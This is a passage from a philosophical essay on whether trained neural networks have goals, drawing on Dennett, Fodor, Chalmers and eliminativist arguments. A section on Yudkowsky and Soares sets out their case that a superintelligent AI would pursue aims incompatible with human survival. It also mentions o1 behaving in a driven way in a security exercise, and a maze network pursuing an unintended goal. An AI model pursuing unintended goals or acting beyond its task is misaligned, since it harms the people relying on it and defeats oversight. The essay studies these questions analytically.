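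The observer then has to correct 50 moves. Each correction takes 10 bits to identify which of the 1,000 moves to correct (2¹⁰ is 1,024) and 2 bits to specify what the network did instead. Another 10 bits give the number of corrections. The total is 200 + 10 + (50 × 12) = 810 bits, a saving of 1,190.

| Description | Bits to state it | Wrong moves | Bits to correct them | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
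| Full list of moves | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Shortest route to the target | 200 | 50 | 610 | 810 |
| The same, but always goes up in the leftmost column | 260 | 30 | 370 | 630 |
| Shortest route to the lower left corner | 200 | 750 | 9,010 | 9,210 |

The last description is right a quarter of the time, no better than guessing, and makes the message much longer. With this code, a 200-bit description no longer shortens the message once it gets 150 moves wrong.

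If the receiver only wants to bet on the network's next move, the observer can leave out the corrections and send 200 bits, with a warning that about 5% of the predictions will be wrong. Adding the quirk about the leftmost column cuts the errors to 3% but makes the description longer. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same data this way. One uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while the other finds some order in what the first treats as noise. Both get rich, and which pattern is better depends on how much money errors lose and how much work each person can do.

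The intentional stance can save far more work than in this example. Dennett describes a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. One rule determines everything that happens, and nothing is hidden. Even so, someone who realises that the cells are playing chess can work out the likely next move in their head, instead of applying the rule to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps.

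A description that compresses a network's behavior may not predict what the network does in new conditions. In the mazes used to train the corner-going network, "shortest route to the corner" would have saved as many bits as "shortest route to the cheese".

### Lecterns, thermostats and lightning

Dennett requires that ascribing beliefs and desires give us new predictive power, since otherwise almost anything might seem to have them. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The compression test gives the same result, since "it doesn't move" is shorter than the story about beliefs and just as accurate.

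Dennett allows thermostats a few beliefs and desires, but with very little content. A thermostat has no concept of heat, because the same mechanism connected to a water tank or a train would regulate the water level or the speed. At most, we can ascribe to it a desire for some quantity to be higher or lower. Suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. The more we add, the harder it is to use the device for anything except heating a room, and the more reason we have to say that its beliefs are about heat. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real beliefs begin.

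The grid network is much closer to the simple thermostat than to a person. If the same coloured squares stood for shelves and a charging station, the network could steer a warehouse robot to the charging station without any change to its weights. We can say that it heads for whatever that patch of colour stands for, but there is little reason to say that it wants cheese in particular. (A giant table of stored replies could also pass Dennett's test, which is an objection about internal structure.)

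A description can be useful without being true. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best. This description helped the electrician work out how to protect a water pump, but few people would conclude that lightning has desires.

Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that calculations which treat the Earth and the Moon as two points are useful but strictly false. Dennett replied by inventing his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere containing all the socks he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help us represent real forces.

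He also argued that reliable success needs an explanation. A nautical chart helps sailors off the coast of Maine more than a road map of Kansas does because the chart shows the hazards accurately. Astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

This is a good argument that the behaviour has some order, but not that a stored goal produces it. Dennett treats these as separate claims, and to show why, he produced similar pictures of black bars in two ways. In the first, the program printed exact bars and added noise. In the second, it scattered dots around five centres, then repeatedly took a small window of dots and turned them all to the majority colour. The second process sharpened the bars gradually without using an exact template, so someone who saw only the finished picture could not safely infer that a template existed.

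### Whether the observer decides

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Robert Nozick objected to this kind of view by describing Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would find us as simple as a clever engineer finds a thermostat. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so it seems that from their point of view we would have no beliefs.

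By 1981 Dennett had rejected that conclusion. He argued that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. The Martians might predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The 1991 definition strengthens this reply, because a short description of the data can exist even if nobody needs it.

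This answers the objection to saying that a system has some goal, but not to saying that it has one goal rather than another. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people with different accounts of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both accounts predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they sometimes give different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Whichever observer gets this wrong can treat the error as noise, just as the other did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account is correct, in which case the observer can choose either. Similarly, two engineers might have equally accurate descriptions of a network and still disagree about what it will do in the one situation that worries them.

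List proposes an amendment that makes agency less dependent on the observer. He treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having the licence isn't what makes them able to drive. On this view, Nozick's Martians might lack one kind of evidence that people are agents, but people would still be agents.

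The amendment depends on there being some further fact for the evidence to support. With a driving licence, we can put the holder behind the wheel and find out whether they can drive. List defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A system could have or lack this capacity whatever anyone thought about it, so his definition of agency escapes the objection.

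The strength of the evidence still depends on the observer. List gives particular weight to cases where we can't do without the intentional stance, so engineers could weaken the evidence by learning to explain the same system without that stance. Evidence for gravity doesn't depend in this way on how good physicists are at arithmetic.

List could avoid this by counting only the explanatory advantages that would remain for someone with unlimited computing power. Even the Martians could learn from an intentional explanation which changes to a system would make a difference to its actions, for example. This still wouldn't settle the disagreement about Ella. Dennett says there may be no fact of the matter about which account of her is right. A realist can insist that there is, but if both accounts explain her behaviour equally well, we can't tell from their success which one is right.

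### "Wants" in a dispute about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI would have aims incompatible with human survival. *Learning to Want*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that when they say an AI "wants" something, they mean it will behave as though it does. It will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It need not have human-like desires or feelings. This is close to Dennett's position but more demanding, since it excludes lightning, which is fairly predictable but does not anticipate obstacles.

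Another page of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, argues that training AI on hard problems will tend to produce such behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease through some simple drug discoveries, without much persistence or strategy, but they think curing ageing would take an AI persistent enough to develop an extremely deep understanding of biochemistry. They expect AI systems to become more driven because companies will keep training them to solve bigger problems. They also cite a computer-security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 showed driven behaviour, even though it had been trained to solve puzzles generally and not to hack.

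The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow disagrees in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions to turn input and memory into output, and says such a machine has no desires. He accepts that simple instructions can lead to immensely complex behaviour. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine, from a program's code alone, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. But he argues that our failure to understand an algorithm is no evidence that it has desires. If an AI appears to pursue goals, he says, that is "a property of its training", and treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

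Fortnow is right that ignorance of the mechanism isn't evidence of a goal. This is a problem for anyone who infers "it wants something" directly from "we can't predict this system in any other way", and List's appeal to explanatory need has the same weakness. But Fortnow's description of the machine doesn't contradict what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "wants", because a device that only follows instructions can still find a way around obstacles, as a route planner does. A commenter on Fortnow's post asked whether he thought human brains were doing something fundamentally different from computation. Training may also have given the system a goal, so the fact that it was trained doesn't show that it has none.

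Yudkowsky and Soares define "wants" in a way that experiments can test. Researchers can block a system's usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another. The definition doesn't establish that any particular AI would pass this test. The argument from hard problems gives a reason to expect more driven behaviour in general, but it doesn't show how far that behaviour would extend beyond the tasks used in training. Neither the definition nor the argument identifies the outcomes an AI would pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to end up with the wrong targets, much as evolution gave humans a desire for hot meals instead of a single overriding desire for descendants, but they need a separate argument for that.

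## Whether a goal must be represented inside the system

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of "wants" concerns only what an AI does. Many philosophers think this leaves out the most important requirement for having a goal, which is that some state inside the system represents the outcome and helps to cause the behaviour. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect or, for a goal, satisfied or unsatisfied. A map of the grid is correct if the walls are where it shows them, and the goal of reaching the target is satisfied when the system reaches it.

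### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor was the best-known defender of this view, the representational theory of mind. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he describes how people who think before acting consider their options, work out what each would probably lead to, rank the results and choose the action with the best one. Most of those results never happen, and something that never happens can't affect anybody, so the person must be comparing representations of the results that are inside them at the time. Fodor also argues that every serious theory of deciding treats it as a computation, and that a computation needs representations to work on.

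Goals that turn out to be impossible raise a similar point. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The stream no longer exists, so it can't be drawing the salmon upriver, but a state of the salmon that represents the stream could still be driving it.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that, for an internal state to count as a representation, Fodor required it to have causal powers and to affect behaviour in ways that match ordinary reasoning. For example, a mouse that wants cheese should go left if it believes the cheese is on the left, and right if it comes to believe the cheese is on the right. A state that made the mouse turn left whatever it believed would not count as a desire.

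The argument is convincing for systems that compare possible outcomes, but it gives no reason to think that every system with a goal does so. A grid network made up of rules of thumb responds to where the target is now, so nothing in it needs to represent reaching the target in the future.

Dennett offered a chess program that brings its queen out early as a counterexample to Fodor's view that the contents of a system's thoughts must be represented inside it. Fodor replied that the rules a machine follows needn't be represented. On his account, the program doesn't think that it should get its queen out early.

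### What biologists mean by a goal

Biologists ascribe goals to many things that don't think. Okasha distinguishes three senses in which they do so, only one of which requires a representation by definition.

In one sense, a process has a goal if it reliably reaches some endpoint, as when a tadpole turns into a frog or the body keeps the water content of the blood at 90%. The philosopher Ernest Nagel characterized such processes by their plasticity, meaning that they can reach the endpoint from different starting points and by different paths, and their persistence, meaning that they compensate for disturbances along the way. He had to add another condition to exclude a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from wherever we release it.

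Researchers who study animal minds use a more demanding definition than Nagel's, in which behaviour is goal-directed if it comes from states like beliefs and desires. An insect flying towards a light has a goal in Nagel's sense but probably not in this one.

Evolutionary biologists also talk about animals as if they were agents trying to reproduce. They might say that worker honeybees eat each other's eggs because they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true, so the statement is about why the behaviour evolved. Okasha thinks such talk is useful when an organism's traits all work towards the same end, and misleading when they don't. The traits of an ant infected with a liver fluke serve different ends. Its foraging helps the ant, but every evening it also climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a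 sheep is likely to eat it, which helps the fluke.

The claim that a grid network's goal is the cheese can mean any of these things. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained had the corner as its goal in Nagel's sense. By analogy with evolution, someone might say its goal was the cheese, because its trainers rewarded it for reaching cheese. Both statements can be true whether or not anything inside the network represented the corner or the cheese, so two people could agree about all its behaviour and still disagree about its goal.

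Okasha doubts that Nagel's sense picks out a single natural category. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb does not help us understand how a salmon finds its stream, and people are prone to see purposes where there are none. He suggests that the category would be real if all these processes depended on an inner representation of the endpoint, whether conscious or not. This is a reason to look for representations if we want a general science of goals. We don't need a single natural category if we only want to know whether a particular network steers towards the target.

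### Testing what a rat wants

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defends the proposal against critics. Heyes and Dickinson worry that such explanations are too hard to refute. People can explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants, so anyone who offers such an explanation needs to specify what would show it to be wrong.

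Experimenters test for desire by devaluing the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenters let it eat pellets until it is full, then offer it the lever and the chain together. If the rat was pressing the lever to get pellets, it should now prefer the chain. If it was pressing out of habit, it will go on pressing, because a habit connects the sight of the lever to the action without any evaluation of the result.

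Experimenters usually run this last stage without rewards, because otherwise the rat could discover during the test that it no longer enjoyed what the lever produced. Without rewards, it has to combine what it learned earlier, that the lever gives pellets, with its present lack of interest in pellets. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a version of the test for people, in which participants learn what they get by tilting a vending machine left or right. The experimenters then tell them that one of the two outcomes is worth fewer credits, and see which way they tilt the machine when it gives no feedback.

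To test whether a rat believes that pressing a lever produces pellets, experimenters deliver the pellets whether or not it presses. A rat that keeps track of what pressing achieves will press less.

Pigeons can fail this kind of test. A pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal predicts food will peck at the signal. If experimenters then withhold the food whenever it pecks, the pigeon eventually stops. Once it stops, the food returns, so the signal predicts food again and the pigeon goes back to pecking. Heyes and Dickinson show one bird going through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and they report that the cycle can often continue indefinitely. In ordinary conditions, pecking at a sign of food looks like a sensible way to get it. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that we can distinguish rational behaviour from merely well-adapted behaviour only in conditions unlike those the animal is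 adapted to.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, since the experimenters may have changed the wrong thing. For example, rats that are thirsty instead of hungry change how hard they work for sugar solution only if they have already drunk it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could easily conclude that the rats were acting out of habit.

Passing the tests doesn't show that an animal has anything like sentences in its head. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) argues that a theory built from learned associations between actions and outcomes can capture the psychology of belief and desire.

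Once trained, the grid network would fail both tests. Its weights no longer change, so it would choose the same moves even if its trainers began to penalise it for reaching the target or someone rewired its controls. By these standards, the network has a habit of going to the target.

The hand-written route planner would also fail the devaluation test. If its destination burned down, it would still plan routes there, because nothing connects the value of the destination to the line of code that names it. So a system can have a stored goal and still fail, because the tests also require a way for the system to revise what it pursues when the outcome loses its value. Okasha thinks the belief test is too strict even for animals, since an animal might act on a desire without being able to learn which actions cause which results. His own criterion, which he admits is vaguer, is that the behaviour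 be so flexible and complex that no other kind of explanation is feasible.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation on any subject by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and prints the next line. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that all the intelligence belonged to its programmers. Nobody could build it, because the list would be far too long, but Block only needed it to be possible in principle. If it is, then whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

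We could build a small machine of this kind for the grid. An eight-by-eight grid with no walls has 64 squares for the player and 63 for the target, which makes 4,032 situations. Suppose we use the route planner to find the best move in each situation, store the moves in a list, and then remove the planner. A player following the list reaches the target from any starting point, even if someone pushes it off course along the way. The list therefore has both of Nagel's marks of a goal-directed process.

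Walls make it impractical to store a separate answer for every situation. Each of the other 62 squares can be open or blocked, so there are up to 2⁶² × 4,032 situations, or about 1.9 × 10²², far too many for a network with 4.8 million weights. If the network does well in new mazes drawn at random from that range, it must be using some method that covers many mazes. Block's machine therefore gives us little reason to suspect that a successful grid network is only a list of answers.

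It is less clear what we can conclude about goals from the machine. Block's argument was about intelligence, and a thermostat can arguably have a goal without being intelligent. But suppose we agree that a mere list has no goals of its own. A representationalist might say that this is because the list doesn't store one. To test this, suppose we add a second list, which takes the player to the lower left corner, and a switch that selects which list to use. The switch fits the definition of a goal variable. Yet the machine still only looks up answers that somebody else worked out, and anyone who thought the first list had no goal should think the same of the pair. The list lacks suitable processing. The example rules out some kinds of internal organisation, but it doesn't show that a system must store its goal.

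### Three demands

"A goal must be inside the system" can therefore mean at least three things. The strictest version requires the system to store the goal explicitly and separately from everything else, like the planner's line of code. A weaker version requires some state that plays the goal's role, even if it is spread over many parts, as with the three units whose majority determined the destination. The weakest requires only processing that adjusts to obstacles, and no state needs to mark the outcome as the thing to reach. The pair of lists with a switch fails all three versions, because it fails the weakest and the two stronger ones include it.

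| What produces the moves in the grid | Separately stored goal | Some state in the goal's role | Processing that adjusts to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with one line for the destination | yes | yes | yes |
| Network whose goal is the majority of three units | no | yes | yes |
| Several thousand rules of thumb | no | no | yes |
| List of answers for every situation | no | no | no |
| One memorised sequence of moves | no | no | no |

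To show that a trained grid network meets the strictest requirement, researchers would have to find one small part of it, edit that part, and see the network head for a different object in many mazes. Few people would insist on this after seeing the three-unit network. Its goal is as real as the planner's and causes its moves in the same way. The only difference is that no part of the network is devoted solely to the goal, and it is hard to see why that should affect whether the network has one.

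The second demand is a more reasonable version of representationalism. It requires that some combination of changes can redirect the network without impairing its ability to get around walls. If so, the network represents its destination separately from how to get there, and a researcher could change the first without the second. Fodor's mouse example also requires this separation, since the same desire has to work with different beliefs.

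For the weakest demand, behaviour in new mazes together with the network's limited size may be enough evidence. But behaviour that follows a simple rule can look planned. Portia spiders hunt by making long detours, losing sight of their prey on the way, and they seem to survey the ground first. Okasha recounts experiments showing that the spider doesn't plan a route, but chooses its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines. Someone who explained the detour by a plan would be wrong, and would presumably also mispredict where the spider would go if an experimenter moved the lines. The spider still tends to reach its prey by going round obstacles. Meeting the weakest demand supports a claim about that tendency under conditions where the rule works, but not a claim that the spider would find another way if the rule failed.

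There is also no sharp line between a large collection of rules and a list of answers. A few thousand rules that cover trillions of mazes clearly do more than list answers, whereas a collection with one rule for each maze is just a list. Most of the disagreement about whether rule-following networks have goals is about cases between these two.

### A log of beliefs and desires

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme that, if successful, would reveal a network's goals. The programme looks for propositional attitudes, which are attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". Most research on the contents of networks looks for concepts, but Chalmers points out that a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't.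 Even identifying the complete proposition wouldn't be enough to establish a goal, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

Chalmers therefore sets researchers the challenge of thought logging. A thought logger would take in the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and print a running list of the network's attitudes. In his chess example, the log would show the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the new goal of making that move, and finally the move. A full log might be infinite, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests listing only the attitudes that are active at the time, the most significant ones, or those that answer a particular query.

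The logger would need a psychosemantics, a theory of which computational facts make it true that a network has a given attitude. Chalmers finds two ideas in most versions of such a theory. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a state that varies with the target's position represents that position. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. On this second view, a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

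Probing is much easier to apply to beliefs than to goals. Researchers can train a probe to read a target's position because they know where the target is in each training image. A goal usually concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so the image contains nothing to compare it with. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need examples of networks whose goals they already knew. Chalmers accepts that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals without independent information about them. The alternative is to identify a goal by how the network uses its internal states, but theories based on use often fail to settle exactly what a state represents.

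His proposal doesn't require a separately stored goal. He says that a system can have propositional attitudes without a "language of thought", and he counts even a thermostat as having goals in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind. He asks which attitudes the computational facts support, and a pattern spread over the whole network could support an attitude.

One of Tsvetkov's objections in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a draft reply to Chalmers, is that researchers may be finding separate concepts and combining them into propositions themselves. Suppose a language model reads that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos. Experiments suggest that it attaches one tag to "Bob" and "Peru" and another to "Alice" and "Laos", and a probe can use the tags to recover who lives where. Tsvetkov compares this to giving two computer files the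 same folder label, which doesn't merge them into one file. She argues that a proposition would have to be a single structure with the concepts as its parts.

This seems too strict, for the same reason that requiring a separately stored goal was. If the rest of the model uses the tags to answer "Peru" when someone asks about Bob, the tags join the two concepts, even if no single vector contains both. But if only the researchers' probe uses the tags, Tsvetkov is right that the proposition is the researchers' work.

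Her objection about attitudes is harder to answer. Networks often store many features in overlapping patterns of activity, so a single pattern may contribute to several attitudes, and an attitude may depend on several patterns. For example, researchers have found a direction in language models' activity that switches the models between refusing and complying with requests. This direction may not correspond to a single desire to refuse, because later work suggests that several independent directions are involved, perhaps corresponding to different reasons for refusing. A logger would have to identify which concepts were active, how they combined and whether the result was a belief or a desire, and overlap could cause errors at each step.

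Tsvetkov also thinks that the infinite log is a more serious problem than Chalmers allows. If the log lists only active attitudes, it will leave out whatever the network has stored in its weights, such as a stereotype that affects its answers without becoming an explicit thought. The grid network may be an extreme case. If it only pursues one kind of target, its goal might be built into its weights, and a log of its activations would show a map and a series of moves but no goal. The log's infinite length is less of a problem for goals than for beliefs. Believing that a move will win commits someone to believing that it will win or the moon is made of cheese, but wanting to win gives them no similar reason to want that either they win or the moon is made of cheese.

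### Ascribing goals without a log

People have always ascribed goals to one another without a complete thought log, or list of a person's attitudes. Chalmers notes that for humans we have only piecemeal logs, based mostly on behaviour and occasionally on known links between brain states and attitudes. If ascribing a goal required a complete log, nobody would be justified in saying that a friend was trying to catch a train.

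A representationalist can accept this. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is, and the same distinction applies here. A state of the friend's brain may make the statement about the friend true, even though our only evidence is that the friend is running towards the station.

We can also start looking for goals before settling what a goal is. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, points out that chemists once sorted samples of gold by density, colour and hardness. Defining gold by those properties at the start would have been a mistake, since gold could have turned out to come in more than one form, as carbon does. We can likewise treat goal ascriptions based on behaviour as provisional.

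But the human case is a poor guide to how much confidence a provisional ascription deserves. We know that other people have brains like ours, and Okasha cites evolutionary continuity and similar nervous systems as reasons for extending desires to some animals. Neither reason applies to a trained network. When a friend runs for the train, our shared background lets us rule out that the friend is really heading for the northeast corner of the station. We lack that background with a trained network, and the grid network did turn out to be heading for the northeast corner of its grid.

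Goldstein and Levinstein's work on whether large language models have beliefs, desires and intentions shows why it helps to ask about representations and behaviour separately. They argue that the models have robust internal representations of the world because they meet five conditions drawn from the main philosophical theories, including Fodor's two. But a system could represent the world and still behave too haphazardly to count as wanting anything, and they think it is an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act.

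Some of the evidence on that question is favourable. Models that write software can break a large task into smaller ones, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution: a user's instructions set the goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first reason is not very persuasive on its own, since an employee told to fix a fault can sincerely want to fix it. The patchwork would matter more, because there might then be no single outcome that the model's actions promote.

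They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A slight change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its actions as means to one end. One of the two replies they consider is that each conversation may involve a different agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another wrote the day before. This reply saves the ascription by limiting it to a single conversation, so we can no longer use what a model pursued in one conversation to predict what it will pursue in another.

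A model whose answers vary may still have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. This would be a substantial discovery if true, but it is easy to make the explanation fit whatever the model does, just as one can always say that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is. To avoid this problem, the explanation would have to predict which answer each user will get before the model gives it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing how far a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt. They also expect the question to become easier for representationalists than for those who rely on behaviour, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. That access will settle the matter only if researchers can also agree on what would count as a goal inside the model.

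## Reductionist and eliminativist objections to goals

Anyone with a network's weights can calculate every move it will make without referring to a goal. Some people conclude that a goal must be part of the mechanism, others that goals are patterns in behaviour, and others that there are no goals. All three positions are sometimes called reductionism, but they disagree about what would make it true that a network's goal is the cheese.

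If goals are identical with mechanisms, a network with a goal must contain some state that plays the causal role of a goal, and the goal is that state. On this view, a route planner's goal is the line that specifies its destination, much as the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules. People who hold this view expect to find such states, and they should withdraw the ascription if a thorough search finds none.

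If goals are patterns of behaviour, a network has the goal of reaching the cheese if "it goes to the cheese" is a good short description of what it does and would do. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call this view goal reductionism. On their account, a network learns many rules of thumb for different situations, which observers may or may not choose to sum up as a goal.

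Eliminativists think that no network has the cheese as its goal, and no mouse does either, because beliefs, desires and goals as we ordinarily conceive them do not exist. The usual comparison is with witches. People once blamed witches for local disasters, then found better explanations and stopped believing in them. (The causal exclusion argument threatened only the idea that goals cause anything, whereas eliminativists deny that there are any goals to do the causing.)

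### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made the best-known argument from neural networks to eliminativism in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Connectionism is the project of modelling the mind with neural networks. They argued that if networks of a certain kind are correct models of human memory, there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether such models are correct. They wrote mainly about beliefs but said the argument extends to desires and other attitudes.

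Ramsey and colleagues' first premise concerns folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They hold that this practice treats each belief or desire as a separate state, which has a content and can be active or idle independently of the others. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant, and she goes to her office, where she can do both. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about which desire moved her, and it could be that only her desire to see the assistant did, even though the e-mails would have been reason enough on their own.

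The second premise is that some networks store information in a way that rules out such facts. Network A, a small network trained to judge whether sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" were true, illustrates this. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, so everything it learned was in 68 connection weights and five biases (constants added to the units' summed inputs). After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

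Each judgement Network A made used many of its weights, and each weight contributed to many judgements. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur helped the network to accept "Cats have legs", because no part of the network stores only that information. They also trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and they could not identify any one difference as the added belief.

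A false theory can still be about real things, so the argument needs one more step. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus's theory still included planets. Caloric, the elastic fluid that scientists once took heat to be, doesn't exist, because nothing in the later theory of heat resembles it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, though they accept that how much resemblance is enough is a judgement call.

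### Replies to the argument

Dennett's chess program that brings its queen out early is a reason to doubt the first premise, because attributing an attitude to it was useful even though nothing inside it stored that attitude. Stich concedes in *Do True Believers Exist?* that, on the kind of view Dennett often seems to hold, no discovery about mechanism could show that creatures lack beliefs, as long as they behave in the right way. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defends a minimal reading of folk psychology that even radical forms of connectionism would not refute.

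The premise has some support, because we often ask which of two reasons someone acted on and expect an answer. But we can expect an answer without assuming that the two reasons are in separate places. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that individual beliefs must be able to cause actions but rejects the rest of propositional modularity. On the test he proposes, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it, so we don't have to find the belief to apply the test. If I see a car crash and dial 999, my belief that there has been a crash passes, but my belief that cats have fur fails because I would have dialled without it.

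Stich objects that the test gives the wrong answer when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. Suppose he reaches this conclusion by thinking only of the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test implies that the belief about the train was not a cause.

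We can repair Clark's test by asking what Clouseau would have concluded if he had lacked the belief about the train and the belief about the hotel had stayed idle, as it actually did. He would have concluded nothing, so the belief about the train was a cause after all. But this repair assumes that an idle belief differs from an active one, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that this is true in Network A. So Clark's reply works only for networks in which something internal changes when a particular belief comes into play, and we have to examine a network to find out whether this happens.

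The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whose account of connectionism Ramsey and colleagues drew on, took a different view from theirs. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he proposed that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. He compared the relation between connectionist models and older models of the mind to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, answered that if Smolensky's project succeeded, the consequences could be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested. The comparison with physics seems to favour Smolensky, though, because physicists who accept quantum mechanics still believe that planets have mass and momentum. Even Ramsey and colleagues admit that it isn't clear the move to quantum mechanics did away with anything.

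Smolensky later replied to them directly in a paper subtitled "A case for belief", which addressed their claim that connectionist theory can describe nothing common to all networks that store the information that dogs have fur. A simpler network than theirs shows why this claim is too strong. In their code, "Dogs have fur" switches on inputs 1, 2, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15 and 16. Suppose a network has no hidden units and accepts a sentence whenever its weighted sum of inputs plus its bias is above zero. Then all such networks that accept "Dogs have fur" share an exact property: the weights on those eight inputs and the bias add up to more than zero. Network A's hidden units make the corresponding property more complicated, but a shared property must still exist because the weights determine the answer.

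This gives the networks a common property, but not separate beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues could say that the property is only a disposition to accept the sentence, and that nothing makes this disposition active on one occasion and idle on another. They make the same objection to identifying beliefs with dispositions to produce patterns of activity in the hidden units. They object to identifying a belief with the pattern itself because the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials.

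Their argument also requires more than information being spread across many parts. Haybron (2000) argues in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* that any problem comes from superposition, where the same parts store many items, and not from distribution, where many parts store one item. The network whose goal was the majority of three units had a distributed goal without superposition, and we could say exactly when the goal was "left" and what followed from changing it.

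Superposed information might still be separable in some way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that its pieces are very hard to find, yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden code like this in their networks would seriously undermine their argument. They place the burden of proof on the critic, which was reasonable when nobody had found such a code, but the second premise is a claim about particular networks that research could overturn.

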